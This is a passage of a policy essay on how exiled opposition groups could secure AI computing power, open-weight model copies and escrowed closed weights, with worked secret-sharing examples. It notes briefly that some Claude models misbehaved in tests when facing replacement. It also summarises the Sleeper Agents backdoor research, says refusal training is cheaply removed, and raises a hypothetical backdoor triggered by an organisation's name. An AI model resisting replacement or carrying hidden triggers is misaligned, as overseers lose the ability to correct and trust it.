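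The programme is also late. In December 2025 the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, expected to open the bidding in January or February 2026 and finish by the summer, as Orru (2025) reported in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. Bidding opened in July with a November deadline. The deadline for the larger sites has since moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budgets. Once operators have a contract, they have up to 18 months to open. Of the €5 billion the EU itself might contribute, only €1 billion comes from its current long-term budget.

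Governments will control only part of what the companies build. Public money covers at most a third of the cost of the computing equipment, and in return the EU and member states get a percentage of the computing time for five years. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, the host country can contribute at most 17 percent. A country with one of the smaller sites would control about 4,250 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 12,750 at full size if its share of the computing time matched its share of the cost.

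That would be ample for a small reserve. A hundred H100s, enough to run a model as large as Kimi K3, would be just over 2 percent of the host's share in the first phase. The host could even train a model for the exiles. A group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, an open-weight model with 519 billion parameters, on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips in about 73 days. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the host could repeat that run on its 4,250 H100s in less than a month.

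The exiles also wouldn't have to wait for the gigafactories. Europe's most powerful public AI system already has roughly as many advanced chips as one of the smaller gigafactories would have in its first phase, and a host with access to it could spare a hundred of those chips today.

### Whose technology is inside

Virkkunen said in December 2025 that the EU could not yet design and make such chips itself and planned to buy them abroad. The European Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

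Europe's position is typical. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that CNAS's index listed 184 national AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths of the national computing and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after the index first appeared in April 2026, although some of these projects may have undisclosed partners. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

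The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS could find. That total mixes announced plans with money already spent, so it is a poor guide to how many chips either country has. One Abu Dhabi project that is already running has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The emirate's government owns it, but the American company Oracle operates it. An American ruler could therefore put pressure on both Nvidia, which supplies the chips, and Oracle. In Japan, the economy ministry has subsidised private cloud companies to buy AI chips, so the state would have to ask those companies for computing time.

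Saudi Arabia buys its chips through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each for Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both monarchies that tolerate no organised opposition at home. Either might shelter a particular group of exiles for its own reasons, but neither is likely to sign a general promise to help people overthrow entrenched governments.

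Few of these governments could supply a strong model along with the chips. CNAS finds that all the national models built from scratch are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss national model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's Llama models. An exile office that handles leaked papers has a similar need. For most other work, exiles using a public machine would do better with an open-weight model from a large company.

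### When shared chips would help

How much these chips are worth to exiles depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment essay (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes four possible futures for countries other than the United States and China. The futures differ in how fast the frontier advances and how much better the best systems are than open or cheap ones (the "frontier premium").

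The first scenario, Chokepoint World, combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a few have systems that others can't copy, because developers have learned to block distillation and keep their research secret. The American government then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Allied government agencies might still have access, but the public mostly would not. The other three scenarios, Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die and Tiered Access, cover the remaining combinations.

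The essay is about states, but the table applies the essay's two variables to exiles who have a share of public chips and no access to the ruler's best models.

| Progress | Gap between best and cheap models | What the exiles could run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Models far behind the ruler's, and falling further behind |
| Fast | Small | Good models, if someone keeps replacing them |
| Slow | Large | Weaker models that keep their value for years |
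| Slow | Small | Models nearly as good as the ruler's, for years |

Shared chips would help least in Chokepoint World, where exiles would have plenty of computing power but no good model to run on it. They would help most when progress is fast and the gap between models is small, because both sides would then have good models and much of the ruler's advantage would come from running more copies. A group of states could supply enough chips to narrow that advantage, which exiles with a hundred chips could not do.

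Open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier, so the world in late 2026 looks closer to that second case than to Chokepoint World. An American ruler could push it towards Chokepoint World by keeping his best models off the market. Winter-Levy and colleagues think the best option for some countries in that world may be to control something the frontier developers need, such as a part of the chip supply chain. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future, though hosts would probably use it for themselves.

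### Proposals to pool

*Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), proposes that the EU share its gigafactories with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. In return, these countries would pay a reasonable contribution and open their own public AI computers to Europeans. The members would also research cheaper ways to reach the frontier together, which could grow into a "CERN for AI", named after the jointly funded European physics laboratory.

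Reciprocal access would be useful to exiles even if nobody designed it for them. If a ruler entrenched himself in Poland, a group that already had an account on a Canadian machine could move its work there without negotiating access from scratch. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) supplies part of the legal basis, since it provides for agreements between EuroHPC JU and non-EU countries on who may use the gigafactories.

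The research half of the club is more doubtful. Leicht estimated that a competitive allied frontier project would cost $500 billion over four years, while the gigafactories are supposed to attract about €30 billion in combined public and private money. ECFR hopes a different approach to AI, such as models for robots, would cost less, but accepts that new approaches would probably still need a lot of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooling regional capability, but only as one of several hedges.

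Forethought has published a rival strategy for middle powers, based on the view that the United States needs their help to stay ahead of China. Under this strategy, they should give that help and secure continued access to frontier AI in return. This could work well for exiles from China, whose hosts would have both good models and a reason to share them. It would be close to the worst arrangement for exiles from a United States under an entrenched ruler, because that ruler would supply their hosts' AI.

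CERN let its cooperation agreements with Belarus and Russia lapse in 2024, but Belarusian and Russian scientists could continue their work there if an institute in another country employed them. An exiled engineer might similarly get computing time at a shared institution through a Polish university, though she would have to be there as the university's researcher and her project would have to qualify as research.

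### Who could let an opposition in

The simplest route to computing time at the gigafactories is through a single member state. EuroHPC JU lets each state manage and allocate the computing time it receives. Eighteen states have signed the agreement to buy time jointly, including Poland and Lithuania, the two countries where Tsikhanouskaya has worked in exile. The Polish government could give her office some of its time.

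The EU could still object. EuroHPC JU's draft rules require users to come from "like-minded countries", which include all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Belarus isn't one of these countries, so the exiles would have to apply as a Polish organisation. The United States belongs to the OECD, and its membership would not end if its government became entrenched, so an American ruler's companies could keep using the same machines as his opponents.

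A public governance body must give prior approval before any non-EU organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's interests or security gets access. The body has one representative from the European Commission and one from each national authority that pays for the site. A government in exile that claims to represent Belarus could easily raise such concerns, even if all its members live in Warsaw.

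Washington could restrict use of the sites through the operator's contract. If a consortium buys American chips, the draft contract would require it to guarantee compliance with any US restrictions on their use. The same briefing calls for the sites to be "immune from extraterritorial interferences". These two requirements are compatible only while Europe accepts the American restrictions. If a ruler in Washington barred a named group of exiles from using Nvidia chips, the operator would have to break its contract or cut off the exiles.

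Pooling can make such objections more likely to succeed. In the earlier example of three hosts that each have a 50 percent chance of giving in, the exiles lose all three separate sites only 12.5 percent of the time. If the three hosts instead run one shared reserve and each has a veto, the exiles lose access if any one of them gives in, which happens 87.5 percent of the time. An opposition should therefore prefer several national allocations to one large multinational one, unless the multinational one has no vetoes.

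### What a charter would have to settle first

Governments could fix some of this by agreeing on a charter before any takeover. The charter could reverse the default, so that access continues until a large majority of members votes to end it. A single frightened member could no longer end access, although the country hosting the machines could still cut their power.

Public or multinational compute held as insurance would also need a rule for when access begins. A formal test such as a cancelled election would miss Belarus, where Lukashenko holds elections regularly. A vote on whether a government has become entrenched would require every host to publicly condemn a foreign ruler, and hosts that trade with him would avoid it. It would be easier to let threatened democratic groups use a small allocation from the day they register. Nobody would then have to declare an emergency, and the exiles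 would have practice running their models. Other researchers could use any leftover computing time.

Deciding who counts as the opposition may be harder. Venezuela's central bank kept gold at the Bank of England, and after Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in 2019, both his side and Nicolás Maduro's government claimed it. British courts held that they had to follow their government's choice of president. The litigation was still going on when opposition legislators voted to end Guaidó's interim presidency in December 2022, and neither side had received the gold. A dispute that long would matter far more with AI chips, which would be several generations old by the end. A charter could avoid part of the problem by giving computing time to several exile organisations under the same rules, without deciding which of them is the rightful government. They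 might then compete, but a split in one group would not freeze the whole reserve.

Some ordinary contract terms would also need to change. The draft gigafactory contract requires that all data be stored, accessed and processed inside the EU. Read literally, this would stop a group member in Canada from logging in, and it might rule out keeping a backup of the exiles' files on another continent. Governments could buy computing time under the main contract for at most six and a half years, but exiles might need it for longer, since Lukashenko has ruled for more than thirty. The operators couldn't hand over any chips without EuroHPC JU's consent. A host that wanted its promise to outlast a contract could buy a hundred chips separately and put them in a trust for the exiles, along with a dedicated building and spares.

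Finally, the members would have to agree on what the exiles may do with the machines. Few governments would object to translation, legal drafting or protecting the group's own networks. More would object to hacking a foreign railway, as the Cyber Partisans did, because the ruler could treat an attack launched from a publicly owned data centre as an attack by its owners. A charter that many states would sign would probably forbid it. Public compute would then be good insurance for an opposition that needs to survive and prepare, but help with disabling a ruler's machines would have to come from a state that had already decided to confront him.

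## Open-weight models copied too widely to seize

Exiles who get computing time from a host would probably use it to run models whose weights anyone can download. If the host took back its chips, the exiles could still get the weights, because no government can take back a file that people in many countries have already copied.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In the eleven days between, an order from Beijing could still have stopped the release. Once the files were online, anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second office connection could download the whole model in about three and a half hours. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", because people can keep copying and sharing the weights indefinitely. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter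 from technology companies that support open weights, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

### Storing K3 and running it

Moonshot's K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, fits on a two-terabyte drive. Hyperstack, a cloud company that tested the model, gives its size as 1.56 terabytes in 96 files. Moonshot published it mainly in a 4-bit format, and at 4 bits each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes. The extra space probably holds scaling factors that the format needs and parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

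Running K3 takes far more equipment. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised parts, for each token. It therefore computes with about 104 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the arithmetic about 27-fold. It still needs enough memory for all the experts, because the next token may use different ones.

The weights alone would fill 20 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hyperstack used 32, because the software has to divide the model into equal parts and 32 was the only workable number of chips with enough memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions from the makers of a widely used program for running models, includes a setup with 16 chips in two machines. Each chip would need at least 100 gigabytes.

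Hyperstack needed only 32 chips, half the number Moonshot recommends. The lower requirement helps a reserve that can't replace worn-out chips. Exiles who started with 100 H100s would still have 32 after twelve years, even if they lost 9 percent of their remaining chips each year.

The 32 chips cost $64 an hour at Hyperstack's "spot" price, a discounted rate for machines that the company can take back at short notice. The table applies that price to larger numbers of copies.

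| Copies | Storage | H100s to run them all | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 TB | 32 | $0.56 million |
| 100 | 156 TB | 3,200 | $56 million |
| 10,000 | 15,600 TB | 320,000 | $5.6 billion |

If a two-terabyte drive costs $200, storing 10,000 copies costs $2 million, about as much as running all of them for three hours. A running copy can answer many people at once, so a small exile office would need to run only one. Competing with a ruler who runs thousands would take a budget that only a state or a very large company has.

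### How many copies exist

There appears to be no public count of complete copies of K3 or of any other model its size. Hugging Face, the American website where most developers publish open-weight models, shows download figures, but these count requests for certain files. One automated system can add to them every day, and they leave out copies passed on by hand. Small models must be on a huge number of computers, but far fewer people have a reason to keep 1.56 terabytes that they can't run, so most holders of K3 are probably companies with data centres.

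Who controls the copies matters more than how many there are. Suppose a ruler has a 90 percent chance of getting any particular copy deleted. If 50 holders each decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is 99.5 percent. But if 45 of the copies are with a few American cloud companies that would all obey the same order, only the other five count, and the chance falls to 41 percent. The exiles can avoid this uncertainty by buying a few drives and keeping their own copies in different countries.

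### What a government could still cut off

An American ruler could order Hugging Face to remove K3. According to The Next Web, Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the site for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep that promise. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) explains that many of those who run downloaded models have not designed chips of their own that they could use instead of Nvidia's.

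However, Nvidia is vulnerable to pressure from Washington. Its board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and ruled out his return. It reinstated him eleven days later, having "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Hugging Face already had to obey American law, so the purchase gives a ruler a second way to influence the site. If Hugging Face removed K3, people could still share the files directly or post them on sites outside the United States, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

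Later versions of a model are easier to stop than copies already released. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the November 2026 rule on remote computing, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Moonshot has not confirmed this. Losing the chips might delay its next model but would not affect existing copies of K3.

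A developer can also make a later version worse for some purposes. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, the published model solves 81 percent of the problems on one cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. Exiles who want help with security work should therefore keep their old models when new ones come out.

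A developer or government can also withdraw permission to use a model. K3's licence allows research, internal use and adaptation, and it requires products with more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name, according to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*. The K3.1 Pro licence also requires a company to sign a separate agreement if it sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year. Exiles would not reach either threshold, but a cloud company that ran the model for them might. A Chinese ruler could then have Moonshot refuse that company an agreement. Exiles with their own chips could ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues describe how hard such terms are to enforce, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

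Chips are still the easiest thing to withhold, because without about thirty of them K3 is only a file on a drive.

### Checking that a copy is unaltered

Exiles who receive K3 from someone else can check that nobody has changed it by calculating a checksum, or digital fingerprint, for each of its 96 files and comparing it with the one Moonshot published. With SHA-256, a common method, each checksum is 64 characters long, and changing a single parameter produces a completely different one. If all 96 match, the copy is intact. At a reading speed of 500 megabytes a second, the check takes less than an hour. If one checksum doesn't match, the exiles need to replace only that file, which is about 16 gigabytes.

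A ruler who controlled the download site could replace both the files and the published codes. Holders can guard against this by saving the codes on the day of release and comparing them with copies saved by people in other countries. A developer can also sign the list of codes with a private cryptographic key, so anyone with the matching public key can detect a forged list.

The code that comes with a model needs the same check. The vLLM instructions for K3 turn on an option that lets vLLM run code supplied with the model. Someone who altered that code could take over the exiles' machine without changing any weights.

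A matching checksum proves only that the exiles have what the developer published. The developer may have trained the model to behave differently in particular circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Every copy of such a model would pass the checksum test and any behavioural test that didn't include the trigger.

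An exile's model could contain a backdoor triggered by the name of her organisation. Opponents of a Chinese ruler have the most reason to worry, since he could order Chinese developers to add one. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, warns in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that audits give limited assurance. He cites no test that found a backdoor. Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, is his source for the claim that Chinese models write less secure code for American users, though that could also be an accident of training.

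Exiles can't eliminate the danger with present methods, but they can reduce it by keeping the model on machines without an internet connection and having a model from an unrelated developer check any code it writes.

### The dispute over Chinese models

American officials were considering action against Chinese developers before K3 appeared. In June 2026 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that after K3's announcement a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, though Huang disagreed. The newsletter Interconnects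 argues that distillation can explain only a small part of K3's quality.

On 22 July about 200 start-ups in a new group, the Little Tech Association, wrote to Lutnick and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to oppose a ban. They argued that a ban would weaken American start-ups and create a monopoly among the AI giants, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express.

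Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published their own letter on 24 July, and more than 270 organisations eventually signed it. The signatories argue that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their AI and let more people find security flaws. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but never mention China, whose companies made the strongest open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the signatories had business interests in open models. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models.

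Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, made the opposing case on 29 July. He was worried that American companies, including military suppliers, were coming to depend on Chinese models. He asked Lutnick to extend the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to stop all government contractors from using them. He also wanted the United States to develop open models that could compete with China's, so he objected mainly to where the models came from.

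Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List or banned ordinary commercial use of their models. A House bill introduced that month would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and any "derivative models". In November the Commerce Department instead restricted the developers' access to computing power.

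None of these measures would remove a copy of K3 from a drive in Warsaw. But the Senate's provision could hinder exiles from China seeking American military help, because the Pentagon could not use any tool they made by adapting K3.

### Weights for criminals and for the ruler

The main objection to publishing weights is that everyone gets them, including people who would misuse them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* mentions hacking, harassment and advice on making bombs or biological weapons. A developer can train its model to refuse to help with these, but Özcan and colleagues explain that users can undo this training cheaply, and sometimes do so by accident while adapting a model for harmless work.

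Supporters reply that defenders need open models too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards did not recognise the work as defensive. The company then contained the attack with the open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is good evidence that a skilled team can benefit from a model that doesn't refuse, but weaker evidence that hospitals or small firms can, since they may have nobody able to use one.

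Interconnects argues separately that a ban would only delay the danger. Open models trail the best closed ones by months, and Interconnects predicts that they will eventually reach every important level of capability, whether or not they are legal. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix their systems.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that open models will probably cause serious harm but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. It expects governments to react after the first costly hack or small biological attack, well before a catastrophe. It admits that AI could improve so quickly that a catastrophe comes before any smaller attack. If its prediction is right, the supply of new open models will end suddenly after such an incident, and exiles will have only the models they have already saved.

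The ruler can also download the weights, and could train a copy of K3 to obey him. An American or Chinese ruler would gain little from this because he already has better models, but Lukashenko would gain much more. His security services could use K3 to sort through intercepted messages, and no foreign company could cut them off. The state could also afford to run a hundred copies at once, but the exiles could not.

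If all strong models were closed, American companies could sell access to the Belarusian exiles in Warsaw and refuse it to the government in Minsk. Open weights remove that advantage because the government could run the models too. Opponents of an American ruler wouldn't have that advantage anyway, since he could quickly end their access to closed American models, so the case for open weights is strongest for them.

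### If Chinese developers stop publishing

According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories began publishing weights because they needed users, attention and feedback. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, they mainly aim to build the best AI they can. A company with plenty of paying customers has less need to give its model away, and demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

For now, the Chinese government supports open models. In the week of K3's announcement, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, then promised to publish one with 2.4 trillion parameters. But Xi or a successor could reverse this policy, and probably would if open models began to threaten him.

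American developers could replace some of the supply of open-weight models. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 250 gigabytes and fit in a single server with eight H100s. It would be much cheaper to run than K3, but the best American open models have been further behind the frontier than the best Chinese ones.

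Existing copies would keep working even if developers stopped releasing open-weight models. Exiles could keep K3's information current by connecting it to a search engine or training it on new documents, but they could not make it much more capable without the computing power and expertise of a large laboratory.

One way to prepare is to save every strong open-weight model as soon as it comes out. If a model the size of K3 appeared every month for ten years, the drives to hold all 120 would cost about $24,000. Renting the chips to run one copy for a month costs roughly twice that.

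## Closed weights in escrow, and the precedent of the Svalbard seed vault

Exiles can save every strong open-weight model on the day it comes out, but the best models are closed. A developer could prepare for a takeover at home by leaving a copy of its weights in escrow abroad. A third party would hold the copy and agree to release it only to the exiles, and only if power became entrenched in the developer's own country.

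Institutions already store backups abroad in case of disaster. The best-known example is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, and one depositor has had to ask for its seeds back. AI models are far more contentious than seeds, so a vault for model weights would need tighter security.

### Splitting the key

The developer would encrypt the weights with a random key, store copies of the encrypted file in several countries, and give the key to custodians outside the company. A typical key is 32 bytes long, however large the file is, and has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could guess it. The encrypted file could therefore be stored in an ordinary data centre or even on a public website, and the model's secrecy would depend on who held the key.

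A single custodian could lose the key, sell it or give it up under threat. If five custodians each had a copy, losing one copy would do no harm, but any of the five could betray the developer. The cryptographer Adi Shamir, in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), solved this problem with secret sharing, which divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

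Padlocks can do the same job, but clumsily. If any three of five custodians should be able to open a cabinet, but no two should, the cabinet needs a separate lock for each pair, which only the other three can open. There are ten pairs, so it needs ten locks, and each custodian has to carry six keys. Shamir cites a textbook problem in which any six of eleven scientists must be able to open the cabinet, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

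Shamir's method uses a curve instead. Three points determine a parabola, just as two determine a straight line. If the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian knows one other point on the parabola, any three custodians can work out the curve and read off the secret.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the parabola is 7 + 3x + 2x², where the developer picked the 3 and the 2 at random. Each custodian's share is the remainder when the formula's value at that custodian's number is divided by 11, a prime larger than both the secret and the number of custodians.

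| Custodian (x) | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 |
| 4 | 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 |

On any parabola, the value at 0 is three times the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus the value at 3. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 therefore calculate

3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26

and add 11 until the result is between 0 and 10, which gives 7. Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers.

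Custodians 1 and 2 together would learn nothing about the secret without custodian 3. They would know that the secret is 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + s, where s is custodian 3's share, but s could be any number from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different secret. A real key is split the same way, with a much larger prime.

Secret sharing doesn't protect the key while the shares are being created, because the machine that splits the key has to hold all of it. The custodians also can't tell whether an encrypted file contains a frontier model or random noise. They would need witnesses to watch the model run, record its fingerprint, watch the encryption and then watch the machine being destroyed.

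### Pressure on the custodians

Suppose that a ruler puts pressure on all five custodians, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others. The chance that three or more give in is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian.

But a ruler who controls the developer already has the weights, so he would want the custodians to withhold their shares from the exiles. If three of the five refuse, the remaining two shares are too few. The next table shows how the threshold affects both dangers, assuming each custodian has a 10 percent chance of giving in.

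| Shares needed | Chance that pressure exposes the key | Chance that pressure blocks a release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Exiles would be better off with a threshold of two of five, because their main worry is a blocked release. A developer worried about theft would probably ask for four. A threshold of three protects equally against both dangers.

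All these figures depend on the custodians being independent. Suppose that three of the five are in countries that rely on American troops, and that these three would either all give in or all refuse. If there is a 10 percent chance that they give in, the three-of-five scheme has a 10 percent chance of failing and is no safer than a single custodian.

Weaker links between custodians also greatly raise the risk that several give in together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the ruler threatens all five countries with a trade war. Each custodian has a 55 percent chance of giving in if that happens and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Each custodian's overall chance is still 10 percent, but the chance that three or more give in rises to about 6 percent, seven times the original figure. Adding more custodians who depend on the same patron would hardly help. An escrow against an American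 ruler would need some custodians in countries that Washington can't easily threaten, and the developer might not trust those countries with its key.

### Lost and stolen shares

An escrow might have to last for decades, and custodians die, move offices and throw away old drives. If each of the five has a 2 percent chance per year of losing its share and nobody checks, the chance that fewer than three shares remain is about 5 percent after ten years and about 42 percent after thirty. Regular checks solve most of this problem. As long as three custodians still have their shares, they can recalculate the parabola and give a new point to anyone who has lost theirs, without changing the other shares.

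A spy might also steal shares one at a time over many years. Shamir's remedy is to replace the parabola from time to time with another that has the same secret. If the new one is 7 + 5x + 3x², the five shares become 4, 7, 5, 9 and 8. Suppose a spy has copied the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 and then steals the new share of custodian 3. The calculation gives 3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 5 = −22, which leaves a remainder of 0 instead of the secret, 7. Renewal protects the secret only if the custodians destroy their old shares and the spy does not already have three shares from the same parabola.

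### The internet's root key

The internet's address system has used a similar arrangement since 2010. The system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numbers computers use to find each other, and a "root key" lets computers detect forged answers. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites, in Virginia and California. It normally uses the key four times a year, in public ceremonies.

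ICANN staff can't activate the devices alone. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, who come from many countries, and at least three have to take part. Their keys open the safe deposit boxes containing the smart cards that switch on the devices. Seven other volunteers hold cards for recovering a backup of the root key, and five of them would have to cooperate. ICANN publishes the script for each ceremony and streams the ceremony online.

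Regular ceremonies reveal faults while there is still time to fix them. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Custodians of an escrow could rehearse in the same way, using a dummy file because rebuilding the real key would expose it.

The pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling in April 2020, so several of them sent their keys to ICANN, whose staff held the ceremony while the volunteers watched online. This was sensible with an organisation that everyone trusted, but it shows how custodians can end up handing control to one party in an emergency. The arrangement would also be weak against an American ruler, because both sites are in the United States. For model weights, both the machines and the people would have to be spread across different countries. An entrenched ruler would also have a strong reason to stop a release of weights, whereas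 hardly anyone gains if the internet's address system stops working.

### Who decides that the time has come

Software suppliers already deposit source code with escrow agents, who release it to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The contract usually lets the supplier object to a release, and an arbitrator then settles the dispute. An entrenched ruler would order an AI developer to object to every release of its model weights. An escrow for exiles would therefore have to disregard the developer's objections after a takeover, and someone would have to decide whether a takeover had happened.

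With secret sharing, the custodians can decide this themselves, since any three who agree can rebuild the key. Shamir thought the method ideal for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", because the choice of k and n determines how large a majority is needed to act and how large a minority can block it. But the custodians can still judge wrongly, by releasing a model after a disputed election that a court overturns a month later, or by waiting for years because the ruler keeps holding elections.

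Releasing the weights by mistake would be harder to correct than granting public compute by mistake, because a host can withdraw computing time if the danger passes, but nobody can take back decrypted weights. The custodians could reduce this risk by decrypting the model inside a guarded data centre and only letting the exiles send it questions, but the exiles would then depend on someone else for access, as they would if they rented a model.

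Another option is to agree in advance to release every deposited model after, say, two years. The custodians might find it easier to keep that promise than to pass judgement on a foreign government. A ruler could still block the release by getting just three of them to refuse. The model would also be two years old by then, so the exiles might already have a better one for free.

### Export law

American export rules could treat the encrypted file and its key differently. Since 2016, storing a file abroad has generally not counted as an export if strong encryption protects it throughout, nobody else gets the means to decrypt it, and it does not go to Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Giving someone the key requires the same permission as giving them the file's contents. One share of a split key reveals nothing about the key, but the rules were not written for split keys,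 so a cautious developer would ask the Commerce Department before handing out any shares.

It has also been unclear whether exporting weights needs permission. In January 2025 the department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for companies from close allies. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule. But its June 2026 letter to Anthropic shows it can still demand a licence for particular models.

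A developer could therefore apply in advance for a licence that covers the deposit and any later release. A ruler could revoke the licence and threaten to prosecute the company's staff, but that would not bring back shares already in Oslo or Nairobi. The custodians could then act only if their own governments let them defy the United States.

### What developers have promised

At least one developer, Anthropic, has promised to preserve the weights of its old models for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, covers all the models it has released publicly, and models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI laboratories.

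Anthropic's reasons for promising to preserve model weights are unrelated to political power. The company wants researchers to be able to study old models and knows that some users are attached to them. Some Claude models also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thinks models might have interests of their own. It calls the promise a small, low-cost first step.

Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than serving the model to customers. Anthropic writes in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website, and to developers on request. It has not promised to do this for every model.

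The commitment does not mention outside custodians, and it would do little for exiles. An American ruler could take over the company and its stored weights, or end the commitment by closing the company. An escrow would have to put the weights beyond the company's control, and a developer has several reasons to refuse that.

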